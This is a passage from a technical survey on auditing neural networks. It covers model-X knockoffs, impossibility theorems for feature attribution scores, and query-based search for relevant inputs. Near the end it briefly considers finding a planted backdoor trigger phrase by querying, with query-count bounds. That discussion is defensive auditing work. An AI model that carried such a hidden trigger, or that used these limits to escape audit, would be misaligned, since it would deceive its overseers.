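The drawback is the amount of computation. Getting a p-value as low as 0.001 takes at least 999 repetitions, so testing 1,000 inputs at that resolution could take a million model fits, while knockoffs need only one.

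### Knockoffs step by step

*Model-X knockoffs*, the main method of Candès and colleagues, give each input a fake copy that serves as its control.

**Build the copies.** The copies $\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_d$ must have the *swap property*: exchanging any set of inputs with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all $2d$ variables unchanged. The investigator must also make them without looking at the outputs. If the inputs are independent, a fresh draw of each one is enough. If they are normal with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the investigator can draw copies such that the joint covariance matrix is

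$$\begin{pmatrix} \Sigma & \Sigma - \operatorname{diag}(s) \\ \Sigma - \operatorname{diag}(s) & \Sigma \end{pmatrix}.$$

A copy then has the same correlations with the other inputs as its original, but its covariance with the original is lower than the original's variance by $s_j$. A larger $s_j$ makes the two easier to tell apart.

*Deep Knockoffs* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2018) points out that shuffling the rows of the data would not produce valid copies. Suppose the network uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with it. A shuffled copy of $x_2$ has no correlation with $x_1$ or the output, so the real $x_2$ would look more important than its copy merely because it is correlated with $x_1$. A proper knockoff of $x_2$ also has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, which makes the comparison fair.

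**Compare the scores.** The investigator fits one model to the inputs and copies together and gives each of the $2d$ variables an importance score. The difference between an input's score and its copy's score is

$$W_j = T_j - \tilde T_j.$$

With the Lasso, $T_j$ can be the absolute value of the input's weight. Any fitting method is allowed if it treats originals and copies alike. Swapping a null input with its copy doesn't change the joint distribution of the data, but it reverses the sign of $W_j$. So whatever their sizes, the nonzero $W_j$ of null inputs are independently positive or negative with equal probability. Relevant inputs should mostly have large positive $W_j$.

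**Set the threshold.** Because of this symmetry, the number of inputs with $W_j \leq -t$ is a cautious estimate of the number of null inputs with $W_j \geq t$. For a target rate $q$, the investigator takes the smallest $t > 0$ with

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q$$

and selects every input with $W_j \geq t$. Suppose $q = 0.1$. If 40 inputs have $W_j \geq 0.5$ and six have $W_j \leq -0.5$, the ratio is $7/40 = 0.175$, which is too high. If 30 inputs have $W_j \geq 0.8$ and two have $W_j \leq -0.8$, the ratio is $3/30 = 0.1$, which is just low enough.

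Candès and colleagues prove that the FDR is then at most $q$ for any number of examples, any number of inputs and any relationship between inputs and output. The proof requires knowing the distribution of the inputs exactly. A poor model of the output reduces power but does not invalidate the guarantee. For instance, a Lasso fit would rarely find the two coin flips in the earlier example, but the FDR would still be at most $q$.

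The added 1 in the numerator makes short lists impossible. With $q = 0.1$, the ratio can be low enough only if at least ten inputs are selected. If a network has three relevant inputs, at least seven null inputs would have to come out positive before any came out negative, which has a probability of about $2^{-7}$. The method would therefore return an empty list more than 99% of the time, even if the three relevant inputs had perfect scores. Leaving out the 1 allows shorter lists but weakens the guarantee, because the method then limits the expected value of the number of false discoveries divided by $|\hat S| + 1/q$, which is $|\hat S| + 10$ when $q = 0.1$.

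### Exact copies and near-copies among the inputs

If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, both are null even when the network computes $f(x) = x_1$, because each is redundant given the other. The swap property also forces each knockoff to equal its original. Since $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, the pair must still be equal after we exchange $x_1$ with $\tilde x_1$, so $\tilde x_1 = x_2 = x_1$. No score can distinguish $x_1$ from $\tilde x_1$ except by chance, so the method has no power to find $x_1$.

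The guarantee still holds. If all the other inputs are irrelevant too, every input is null, so any nonempty list consists entirely of false discoveries. The method returns such a list with probability at most $q$. This is consistent with the earlier two-point argument that no method can reliably return the right set, because knockoffs avoid false discoveries here by returning nothing.

If $x_2$ is only a near-copy, $x_1$ is no longer null, but the method may still have little power to find it. For two normal inputs with correlation $\rho$ and variance 1, the largest common value of $s_j$ is the smaller of 1 and $2(1-\rho)$, which gives the following correlations between an input and its knockoff:

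| Correlation between the two inputs | Correlation between an input and its knockoff |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 |

Telling apart two candidates with a correlation of 0.98 takes about 270 examples when the noise has variance 1, according to the formula in the section on correlated inputs. An empty list of selected inputs therefore doesn't show that the network ignores its inputs.

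### False discovery control with neural networks

An early attempt to combine knockoffs with neural networks showed that a valid procedure can find almost none of the relevant inputs. In *DeepPINK*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018) first fed the inputs and their knockoffs straight into an ordinary network. They used 1,000 examples, correlated normal inputs and a target FDR of 0.2. The output was a cubic function of a weighted sum of ten inputs, plus noise. The ordinary network found 89% of the relevant inputs when there were 50 inputs in total, but none when there were 200 or 400.

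DeepPINK adds a layer in which each input and its knockoff feed one unit through two weights that start equal. Training then tends to increase the weight of whichever variable is more useful. With 50 to 3,000 inputs, DeepPINK selected at least 98% of the relevant ones, and the measured FDR was at most 0.13. Lu and colleagues had to estimate the correlations from the data, so the exact guarantee did not apply.

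In December 2025, Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, proved a guarantee for deep networks that requires no knockoffs. The method splits the data into halves, trains a separate network on each, and adds up each input's gradient over all cases in that half. Call the two totals $\xi_{j1}$ and $\xi_{j2}$. The statistic

$$M_j = \operatorname{sign}(\xi_{j1}\xi_{j2})\,\min(|\xi_{j1}|, |\xi_{j2}|)$$

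is positive if the totals have the same sign. For a null input, the signs agree about half the time, so the negative values again provide an estimate of the number of false discoveries.

As the number of inputs grows, the FDR is at most the target in the limit, for any sample size and any number of training steps fixed in advance. The first layer must be fully connected, but the later layers can have almost any design. The assumptions about the data are much stricter:

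- The output depends on the inputs only through a number of weighted sums that is small compared with the number of inputs.
- Rotating the input data in any way that leaves those weighted sums unchanged does not change the data's distribution. Independent normal inputs with equal variances satisfy this, but discrete inputs and many patterns of correlation do not.
- A fixed fraction of all inputs is relevant, and relevant inputs already dominate the largest statistics. For a target of 0.1, Sawaya's condition requires them to make up more than 82% of a fixed share of the inputs with the largest $|M_j|$.

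The last assumption excludes rules in which only a few of many inputs are relevant, which are the usual subject of support recovery. It also requires that the networks rank the inputs well, which is much of what an investigator would like to establish.

Sawaya tested the method on 500 inputs, 250 of them relevant, with a target of 0.1. The averages over 20 runs with independent normal inputs were as follows.

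| Examples | Fully connected: FDR / power | Convolutional: FDR / power | Recurrent: FDR / power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.075 / 0.830 | 0.094 / 0.998 | 0.101 / 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.060 / 0.186 | 0.075 / 0.546 | 0.072 / 0.637 |
| 500 | 0.087 / 0.031 | 0.087 / 0.057 | 0.047 / 0.040 |

The false discovery rate stayed near or below the target throughout, but with 500 examples the networks found at most 6% of the relevant inputs. There is no theorem about power. Sawaya notes that positive and negative gradients can cancel. For $f(x) = x_1^2$ with a standard normal input, the average gradient is zero, so the method may miss $x_1$ even with unlimited data.

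Liao, Shi and Xie (June 2026) also use knockoffs in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*. They train a network with a Lasso penalty on its weights and record the largest penalty at which each weight remains nonzero. An input's score is the sum of these values over its first-layer weights, and a second version also accounts for the later layers. A third version trains the network repeatedly and keeps the inputs that are selected often enough.

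In one test with 100 independent normal inputs, of which 33 were relevant, combining both scores over repeated training found 97% of the relevant inputs with no false discoveries. DeepPINK selected only three inputs on this task, two of them wrong. But the rates varied widely between settings. The target FDR was 0.1, but the measured FDR reached 0.30 with inputs from a skewed Gamma distribution and, for versions that used repeated training, 0.29 in a three-class task with normal inputs.

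Liao and colleagues conclude that their results do not guarantee exact control for arbitrary distributions. Their knockoffs match only the means and covariances of the inputs, which is enough for normal inputs but not for skewed ones. The failure with Gamma inputs was probably avoidable. The simulated inputs were independent, so fresh draws from the same Gamma distribution would have been exact knockoffs. But inaccurate knockoffs cannot be the only cause, given the result with normal inputs. The threshold also omits the added 1, and no theorem covers the repeated training.

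### When an auditor knows the distribution

To apply knockoffs to a trained network, an auditor uses the network's own outputs as $Y$. The network then depends on the selected inputs within the data, apart from a limited share of errors. The auditor also needs to know the distribution of the inputs, and whether they do depends on where the cases came from.

In a log of loan applications, the auditor has to estimate how income, age and debts vary together. A large collection of applications helps, even without the network's outputs. Romano and colleagues train a neural network on such data to generate knockoffs, adjusting it until swapping the original inputs with their knockoffs makes little measurable difference. This can give good approximations, but Romano and colleagues emphasize that the guarantee depends entirely on knowing the distribution exactly.

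The method is harder to apply to natural text because nobody knows the exact distribution of one sentence in a prompt given all the others. A language model can generate replacements, but their distribution may differ from that of the text users write. Even knowing the exact distribution might not help much, because the surrounding words often almost determine a word. In "the United Nations Security ___", nearly every valid knockoff of the last word would be "Council" again, so the method would have almost no power to show that the network uses that word.

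An auditor who can query the network can avoid both problems by choosing the input distribution. Suppose a prompt contains 40 documents, and the auditor flips a fair coin to decide whether to keep or delete each one. The inputs are then 40 independent bits with a known distribution, and a second set of coin flips, never shown to the network, provides exact knockoffs. The limit on false discoveries holds for any chatbot, including one that answers at random. But the result describes how the output depends on each document's presence when documents are deleted at random, which may differ from the document's role in the full prompt.

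If only two or three of the 40 documents matter, knockoffs with a target of 0.1 will almost always return an empty list, so the conditional randomization test is the better choice. To keep the chance of any false entry below 5%, the auditor can select documents with a p-value of at most $0.05/40 = 0.00125$. This requires at least 799 fresh columns of coin flips per document, but no further queries, because the auditor can recompute the scores from the recorded outputs.

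## What attribution scores cannot reveal about a fixed network

Many auditors never query the network and instead rely on a list of attribution scores for a single decision. Even when SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores are exact, two networks that respond to an input in opposite ways can have identical scores.

### One input, two slopes

Take a network with a single input, a baseline of 0 and the case $x = 1$. Completeness requires the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. Now compare two functions:

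$$f_{\text{up}}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \leq 0.9 \\ 10(x - 0.9) & x > 0.9 \end{cases} \qquad f_{\text{down}}(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{20}{9}x & x \leq 0.9 \\ 2 - 10(x - 0.9) & x > 0.9 \end{cases}$$

Suppose two functions of one input both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the case. Every complete attribution method then gives the input a score of 1 for both functions. Near the case, the first function has a slope of $+10$ and the second a slope of $-10$, so raising the input from 1 to 1.1 changes the first output to 2 and the second to 0. The score correctly measures the total change in output between inputs 0 and 1, but it does not determine the slope at 1.

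A function that rises to 1 at $x = 0.9$ and then stays flat also gets the same score, although its slope at the case is zero and small changes to the case don't affect its output. Conversely, $f_{\text{up}}(x) - x$ has a score of 0 and a slope of 9.

### The theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extends this observation to networks with many inputs. In its setup, an auditor wants to know how the output would change if input $j$ moved by up to $\delta$ from its value in case $x$, with the other inputs fixed. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be two possible answers, such as a flat line and a rising one.

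The auditor sees only the scores for this case and applies a test $h$, which turns them into a probability of rejecting $g_0$ in favor of $g_1$. The test's *specificity* is the lowest probability that it keeps $g_0$, taken over all candidate networks that behave like $g_0$ near the case. Its *sensitivity* is the lowest probability that it rejects $g_0$, taken over those that behave like $g_1$ near the case. Both equal 1 for a perfect test. A test that ignores the scores and rejects with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which always add up to 1.

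The theorem concerns attribution methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, where $X$ is drawn from the baseline distribution.
- *Linearity*: if $f$ is a sum of functions of one input each, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then the score of input $j$ is the score that $f_j$ would get on its own.

Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the network is smooth enough along the path from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

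There are also two assumptions. First, input $j$ can take values outside the neighborhood $[x_j - \delta, x_j + \delta]$, and the baseline gives some of those values positive probability. If the baseline is the training data, one training example outside the neighborhood is enough. Second, the class of candidate networks contains the functions that follow $g_0$ or $g_1$ inside the neighborhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, can compute any of these functions with enough units if $g_0$ and $g_1$ are also piecewise linear.

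Under these assumptions, every test based on the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1.$$

An auditor who has only the scores therefore cannot guarantee better results than random guessing. The theorem also holds for groups of inputs.

Later papers sometimes misreport this result. Caraker and colleagues, whose own theorem is about rankings that change on retraining, write that the earlier result proves "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both properties, and the earlier result shows what follows when a method satisfies both.

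### How the construction works

To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues build a network with any chosen behavior near the case and any chosen score. Let $f$ depend on $x_j$ alone and equal $g(x_j)$ inside the neighborhood. On one side of the neighborhood, continue it as a straight line with slope $\beta$. By linearity, we can treat $f$ as a function of one input, and by completeness its score is

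$$\phi_j = g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f(X_j)].$$

Changing $\beta$ changes the average $\mathbb{E}[f(X_j)]$ in proportion, because the baseline sometimes takes values on that side. We can therefore choose $\beta$ to produce any score without changing anything inside the neighborhood.

For example, let the baseline be uniform between $-1$ and $1$, let the case be $x_j = 0$, and let $\delta = 0.2$. Define

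$$f(x) = \begin{cases} -2 & x_j < -0.2 \\ 10x_j & -0.2 \leq x_j \leq 0.2 \\ 2 + \beta(x_j - 0.2) & x_j > 0.2 \end{cases}$$

The two constants cancel in the average, so $\mathbb{E}[f(X_j)] = 0.16\beta$ and the score is $-0.16\beta$, which is 1 when $\beta = -6.25$. If we reverse the signs of $-2$, $10x_j$ and $2$ and keep $\beta$ the same, the function falls near the case instead of rising, but the score is still 1. If we replace all three by zero, the function is flat near the case and the score is again 1. All three functions output 0 at the case and give every other input a score of zero, so seeing the output as well would not help the auditor.

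The bound then follows from the two-point argument in the section on identifiability, with the scores as the evidence. If two networks have the same scores, the test's probability of answering correctly for one plus its probability of answering correctly for the other is at most 1.

Two common inferences from attribution scores are therefore unsafe. The first is that a positive score means raising the input would raise the output, which is what a rejected loan applicant might want to know. The second is that a score of zero means the network ignores the input near this case. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

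The proof covers only inputs that vary continuously, whereas a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. But interactions can cause the same error with yes-or-no inputs. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two criteria applies, and 0 otherwise. If both apply, and neither applies in the baseline, both Shapley scores are zero, even though dropping either criterion changes the output from 0 to 1.

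### Is the gradient better?

The theorem does not cover the gradient, because the gradient is not a complete attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues state that for small enough neighborhoods, the gradient perfectly distinguishes functions that barely change from those that change substantially, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients may do no better than guessing.

The claim about the gradient needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change, because the proof chooses the size of the neighborhood separately for each function. Without this limit, for any fixed size, a function can be flat at the case and rise steeply halfway to the edge of the neighborhood, so its gradient at the case is the same as a constant function's.

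We can round the corners of the three functions above, scale them down until they satisfy that limit, and adjust $\beta$ to keep the scores equal. The gradient still distinguishes all three functions, but the scores do not.

The theorem does not cover LIME either, because LIME is not complete. However, *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) found that neither LIME nor local Shapley values reliably detect locally important inputs, even when both are computed exactly and the inputs are independent.

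### A much smaller class

The theorem requires a rich class of functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a very small one. It contains the functions $f(x) = ax^n - x$ for a fixed $n \geq 2$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the input to be explained is $x = 1$. They conclude that if the baseline average of $X^n$ lies between $\tfrac12$ and 1, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

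Their proof also assumes that the baseline has mean zero, a condition the proposition omits. Write $m$ for the average of $X^n$. The score is then $a(1-m) - 1$, which is positive when $a > 1/(1-m)$, and the slope is $na - 1$, which is positive when $a > 1/n$. The signs disagree for every $a$ between $1/n$ and $1/(1-m)$. This range always includes the interval from $\tfrac12$ to 2, which has a probability of 28.6%. Without the mean-zero condition, the result can fail. With $n = 2$ and a baseline fixed at 0.9, the average of $X^2$ is 0.81, as required, but the signs disagree less than 1% of the time.

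This failure also differs in kind from the one in the main theorem. Let $n = 2$ and let the baseline be normal with mean 0 and variance 0.75. The score is $0.25a - 1$, so an auditor who knows the class can calculate $a$ from the score, and then the slope from $a$. For example, a score of $-0.5$ means that $a = 2$ and the slope is $+3$. The only mistake here is to assume that the slope has the same sign as the score.

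### Experiments on eight datasets

The worst cases might not be typical of real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks, with different random seeds, on each of eight standard datasets (five tables and three image collections).

| Dataset | Type | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wine origin | Table | 100% |
| Credit approval | Table | 80% |
| Chess outcomes | Table | 99% |
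| Protein location in *E. coli* | Table | 85% |
| Age of abalone | Table | Mean squared error of 4.5 |
| MNIST (digits) | Images | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Images | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Images | 80% |

For each network, the researchers took 20 test cases and moved one input at a time to 20 evenly spaced values, up to 10% of the input's range in either direction. They used the resulting outputs to determine the true answers to two questions: whether raising the input increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of other inputs and cases. For images, they treated each pixel as an input and sampled ten pixels.

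They then tried to answer the first question from the size and sign of the score and the second from its absolute value, using 40 cutoffs. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the trade-off between true and false positives was close to that of random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case, did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to random guessing. Results were similar when the inputs moved by 1% to 50% of their range.

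Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every input to its minimum than with one that set every input to its average, but an auditor could not have known this in advance.

The experiments show that two natural ways of using the scores often fail on ordinary trained networks, but not that every possible test would fail. The image results for SHAP are weaker evidence about the theorem because the exact scores were infeasible to calculate, so the software approximated them by blocking out groups of pixels.

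### Completeness against local sensitivity

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) identified a different conflict involving completeness three years before this theorem. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function $w \cdot x + b$ in each. Srinivas and Fleuret consider it natural for the scores to be constant within a region and depend only on $w$ and $b$, since the network responds to input changes in the same way throughout the region. They call this property *weak dependence* on the input, and gradients have it.

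They also define completeness more broadly than above, requiring that the output can be calculated from the scores and the input. (With a baseline, the scores at the baseline can also be used, and the difference between the two outputs is what must be calculated.) They prove that no attribution method can have both properties in general.

The proof counts numbers. With $D$ inputs, a linear piece has $D + 1$ parameters, $D$ weights and one constant, but there are only $D$ scores. Two different linear pieces must therefore share the same scores, and no rule can recover both outputs from them. For example, the gradient is 3 for both $3x + 1$ and $3x + 2$. (The counting step implicitly assumes that scores change continuously with the parameters. Otherwise a method could pack two numbers into one score by interleaving their digits.)

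Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so it cannot satisfy weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. The scores below use a baseline of $(0,0)$.

| Case | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

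All three cases lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. The order of the scores changes only because a different share of the path from the baseline lies in the first region.

The conflict disappears for linear models if the scores also have a baseline, and for ReLU networks without constants, called biases. In such a network the output is exactly $\nabla f(x) \cdot x$. For other ReLU networks, Srinivas and Fleuret give the biases $b$ scores of their own:

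$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b.$$

These *full-gradients* have both properties, but they assign part of the credit to biases instead of inputs. For the earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the input gets zero and a bias gets 1. This accurately describes the network's arithmetic near $x = 2$, but an auditor who wants to know whether the input could ever change the output needs information beyond these scores.

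### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network to answer it. They apply this to an audit of whether small increases in a group of $p$ inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark, can change the output. The auditor draws $n$ random points from the region where each of these inputs rises by at most $\delta$, and reports a dependence if the output changes at any of them.

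A reported change is always real, so the specificity is 1. To bound the sensitivity, the auditor needs a limit $L$ on how steep the network can be. If the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must also change at all points within $\varepsilon/L$ of it. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity is

$$1 - \left(1 - \Bigl(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^p\right)^n.$$

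Their example has ten pixels, $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. They report a sensitivity above 90% with roughly 20,000 evaluations, and the formula gives 22,000.

But this formula assumes that the peak lies well inside the region. If the peak lies in a corner, only a fraction $1/2^p$ of the surrounding cube is inside the region, and the auditor needs about 22 million random evaluations for the same sensitivity. A regular grid is more reliable. With three values per pixel, at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the way to $\delta$, every point in the region is within 0.0084 of a grid point in each pixel, so $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ evaluations are certain to detect any change of 0.01 or more.

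The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. It also depends heavily on $L$, which an auditor may not know. If the network can be ten times as steep, the original formula gives $2.2 \times 10^{14}$ evaluations. Changing a single input requires far fewer, and the next section covers the number of queries needed in general. A limit on steepness does not help attribution scores in the same way, because the functions in the theorem's proof need only moderate slopes.

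### How far the theorem reaches

Evaluating the network at 0.9 and 1.1 distinguishes $f_{\text{up}}$, which gives 0 and 2, from $f_{\text{down}}$, which gives 2 and 0. A method loses this information when it summarizes the whole function in one number per input. The theorem therefore does not show that reliance on an input is unidentifiable.

The theorem is also limited to the scores for a single case. Suppose the auditor obtains the scores for a second case $x'$ that differs from $x$ only in input $j$, with the same baseline. By completeness,

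$$\sum_i \phi_i(x') - \sum_i \phi_i(x) = f(x') - f(x).$$

The right side is the leave-one-out effect of input $j$. So the auditor could answer the question using scores for enough neighboring cases, although comparing the two outputs would be simpler.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that a nonzero interventional SHAP score proves that the input is in the relevant set $S$. All three functions with a score of 1 depend on $x_j$ somewhere, but the score does not determine how they behave near the case.

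Finally, specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so they do not show how often training produces networks like those in the proof. If an auditor can rule out such networks, the scores may be more informative.

### What extra knowledge adds

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how the value of an explanation depends on what the auditor already knows. They start with a class of possible functions and keep only those with the observed output at the case. An explanation is *informative* if keeping only the functions that also match the explanation leaves a strictly less complex set. They measure the complexity of a set $\mathcal{G}$ by how well its functions can fit random labels:

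$$R_n(\mathcal{G}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^n \sigma_k\, g(x_k)\right],$$

where the points $x_k$ come from the data distribution and each $\sigma_k$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.

By this measure, gradients are not informative for the class of all differentiable functions with values between $-1$ and $1$. They become informative if both the slope and the rate at which it changes are limited. For example, if the slope at the case is 10 and can change by at most 20 per unit of distance, then raising the input by 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.9 and 1.1. Without a limit on how fast the slope changes, the function could start decreasing almost immediately.

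Interventional SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores for a case depend only on the tree's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one input value with that case. When inputs are continuous, new cases almost never share a value with it. A deep tree can fit any labels on new cases using tiny leaves that barely affect the average, so the scores do not restrict its outputs on those cases.

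For trees of limited depth, SHAP is informative if $n$ is large enough. Completeness fixes the tree's average output, and a tree whose leaves are all needed to fit the labels may be unable to match that average. The result shows only that the complexity falls, possibly by very little, so an auditor may still be unable to tell which inputs a shallow tree uses.

Günther and colleagues conclude that one cannot deduce "any tangible information" from current explanations unless the developer vouches for the function's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This is too strong, because even for a very deep tree, a nonzero interventional SHAP score proves that the tree uses the input. Their measure of informativeness doesn't count this fact, since the trees that use the input can fit random labels as well as the full set of trees can. For the same reason, it wouldn't count a deep tree's outputs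 for a million other cases as informative about that tree.

Additive functions show why the number of explained cases matters. If $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$, the interventional SHAP score of input $j$ is $g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)]$. The scores from one case are not enough, even if the network is known to be additive, because the functions in the proof of Bilodeau and colleagues are additive. But the difference between an input's scores in two cases equals the difference in $g_j$, so scores from many cases trace out the whole curve of $g_j$.

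Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative for functions with limited slopes if the developer also guarantees that the gradient changes slowly within a stated radius of the case. An auditor who does not trust the developer has to check that guarantee. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries needed for a related task, checking pooled decisions and explanations for consistency.

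### Building attribution from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond to these problems by giving up completeness. They argue that the usual requirements are too restrictive in combination. Suppose a method is complete, gives zero to inputs that the function ignores, and is linear in the stronger sense that the scores of any sum of functions are the sums of their scores. Then for a smooth function and any reference point $x_0$, the score of input $j$ must be

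$$\frac{\partial f(x_0)}{\partial x_j}\,(x_j - x'_j) + \text{remainder},$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. For a linear function the remainder is zero, so all such methods agree. Under a further continuity condition, the remainder is at most proportional to the number of inputs and to the function's greatest curvature. For a strongly curved function with many inputs, this bound allows the methods to differ widely.

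Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and start from functions so simple that a score seems easy to choose. With two inputs between 0 and 1, take a function that equals 1 inside the rectangle $a < x_1 \leq b$, $c < x_2 \leq d$ and 0 outside. They give the first input a score of $d - c$ if $x_1$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and zero otherwise. The reasoning is that when the interval for $x_2$ is long, most values of $x_2$ satisfy it, so the condition on $x_1$ is the one that matters. Sums of many small rectangles approximate any continuous function, and adding up their scores gives

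$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy.$$

This is the average output when $x_1$ keeps its value and $x_2$ varies evenly, which statisticians call *partial dependence*.

Other choices for the rectangles lead to other methods. In general, each score is a weighted average of $f$ over the input space, where the weights may be negative. If $f$ is a ReLU network and the weights are positive, the score is a weighted sum of the values of $f$ at the centers of mass of its linear pieces.

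The partial dependence score does not solve the auditor's problem. For a function of one input, the score equals the output, so it is the same for a rising function and a falling one that have the same value at the point being scored. Interventional SHAP guarantees a score of zero for any input the function ignores, but partial dependence does not. If $f(x) = x_2$, for example, the partial dependence score of $x_1$ is $\tfrac12$.

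However, the framework lets the auditor choose weights that fit the question. To find out whether raising input $j$ by $\delta$ gives a higher output than lowering it by $\delta$, the auditor puts a weight of $+1$ on the case with the input raised and $-1$ on the case with it lowered. With $\delta = 0.1$ and the inputs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the rising, falling and flat functions that shared a SHAP score of 1 get scores of 2, $-2$ and 0. Each new score takes two evaluations of the network.

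## The cost of finding the inputs by querying or reading the network

Two evaluations show whether a particular change affects the output, but an auditor first has to know which change to try. Changing 1,000 inputs one at a time in a given case takes 1,000 evaluations and can still miss inputs that matter only in combination. Well-chosen queries can greatly reduce this number for some networks but help very little with others.

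### Binary search

Suppose the auditor has two cases with different outputs, $a$ and $b$, such as a refused and an accepted loan application. The auditor builds a hybrid by copying $a$ but using $b$'s values for half of the inputs in which the two differ. If the hybrid's output differs from $f(a)$, the auditor keeps $a$ and the hybrid. Otherwise its output equals $f(a)$ and so differs from $f(b)$, and the auditor keeps the hybrid and $b$. Either way, the new pair has different outputs but differs in only half as many inputs.

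After about $\log_2 d$ steps, the two remaining cases differ in a single input, which must therefore be in the relevant set $S$. For $d = 1000$ this takes at most 10 queries.

For example, a network with eight yes-or-no inputs might return 1 only if $x_3 = x_6 = 1$. The search can start with all zeros (output 0) and all ones (output 1).

| Hybrid | Output | Inputs still in question |
|---|---|---|
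| Ones in inputs 1–4 | 0 | 5–8 |
| Ones in inputs 1–6 | 1 | 5–6 |
| Ones in inputs 1–5 | 0 | 6 |

Three queries identify $x_6$. Changing one input at a time from the all-zero case would have found nothing, because at least two inputs must change before the output does. The search proves that the network depends on $x_6$ at some input, but not that it does at either of the original cases. The last hybrid may also describe an applicant who could not exist.

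To find the other relevant inputs, the auditor needs new pairs that differ in output but agree on the inputs already found. The auditor can draw a case at random, redraw all the inputs not yet found, and compare the two outputs. If the inputs are bits and $s$ of them are relevant, the outputs differ with probability at least $1/2^s$ until every relevant input is found. With $s = 10$ and $d = 1000$, each new input takes at most 1,024 pairs on average, at two queries per pair, plus 10 queries for the binary search. Finding all ten takes at most about 20,600 queries on average, whatever function the network computes. By the formula in the section on interactions, the fastest known method for random examples takes about $10^{18}$ steps.

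An auditor who knows that $s \leq 10$ can also tell when to stop. If 7,100 pairs in a row show no difference, the list is complete with 99.9% confidence.

Queries also remove the difficulty of noisy parity. For each bit, the auditor flips that bit in 70 random cases and checks whether the output usually changes. Even if each output is wrong 10% of the time, 140,000 queries are enough to classify all 1,000 bits with 99.9% confidence.

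### Rare conditions

Binary search quickly locates an input once an auditor has two cases with different outputs, but finding such a pair can take a great many queries. Suppose a network returns 1 if $z = 1$ and 20 other bits match a certain pattern, and 0 otherwise. An auditor who sets the other bits at random and tries both values of $z$ will see a difference in only one setting out of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576.

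Choosing the queries more cleverly does not avoid this. Until a query contains the right pattern, every output is 0, as it would be for a network that ignores all its inputs. Each query can test only one of the 1,048,576 patterns. If all patterns are equally likely, a method that makes $q$ queries therefore finds the right one with probability at most $q/2^{20}$, so an even chance requires at least 524,288 queries. Each additional bit in the pattern doubles this number. A four-word trigger phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possibilities.

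A search that finds nothing still gives evidence about how often an input matters. If changing $z$ makes no difference in $n$ random settings, the auditor can be 95% confident that it matters in fewer than about $3/n$ of all settings. After 3,000 settings, the limit is 0.1%. This limit holds only for the distribution the auditor sampled from, and a developer who planted a trigger would presumably have chosen one that ordinary prompts don't contain.

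If the log contains even one case with the pattern and $z = 1$, binary search can start at once, because the output for that case differs from the output for almost any other. A log and a limited number of queries can therefore be much more useful together than either would be alone.

### Deleting random parts of a prompt

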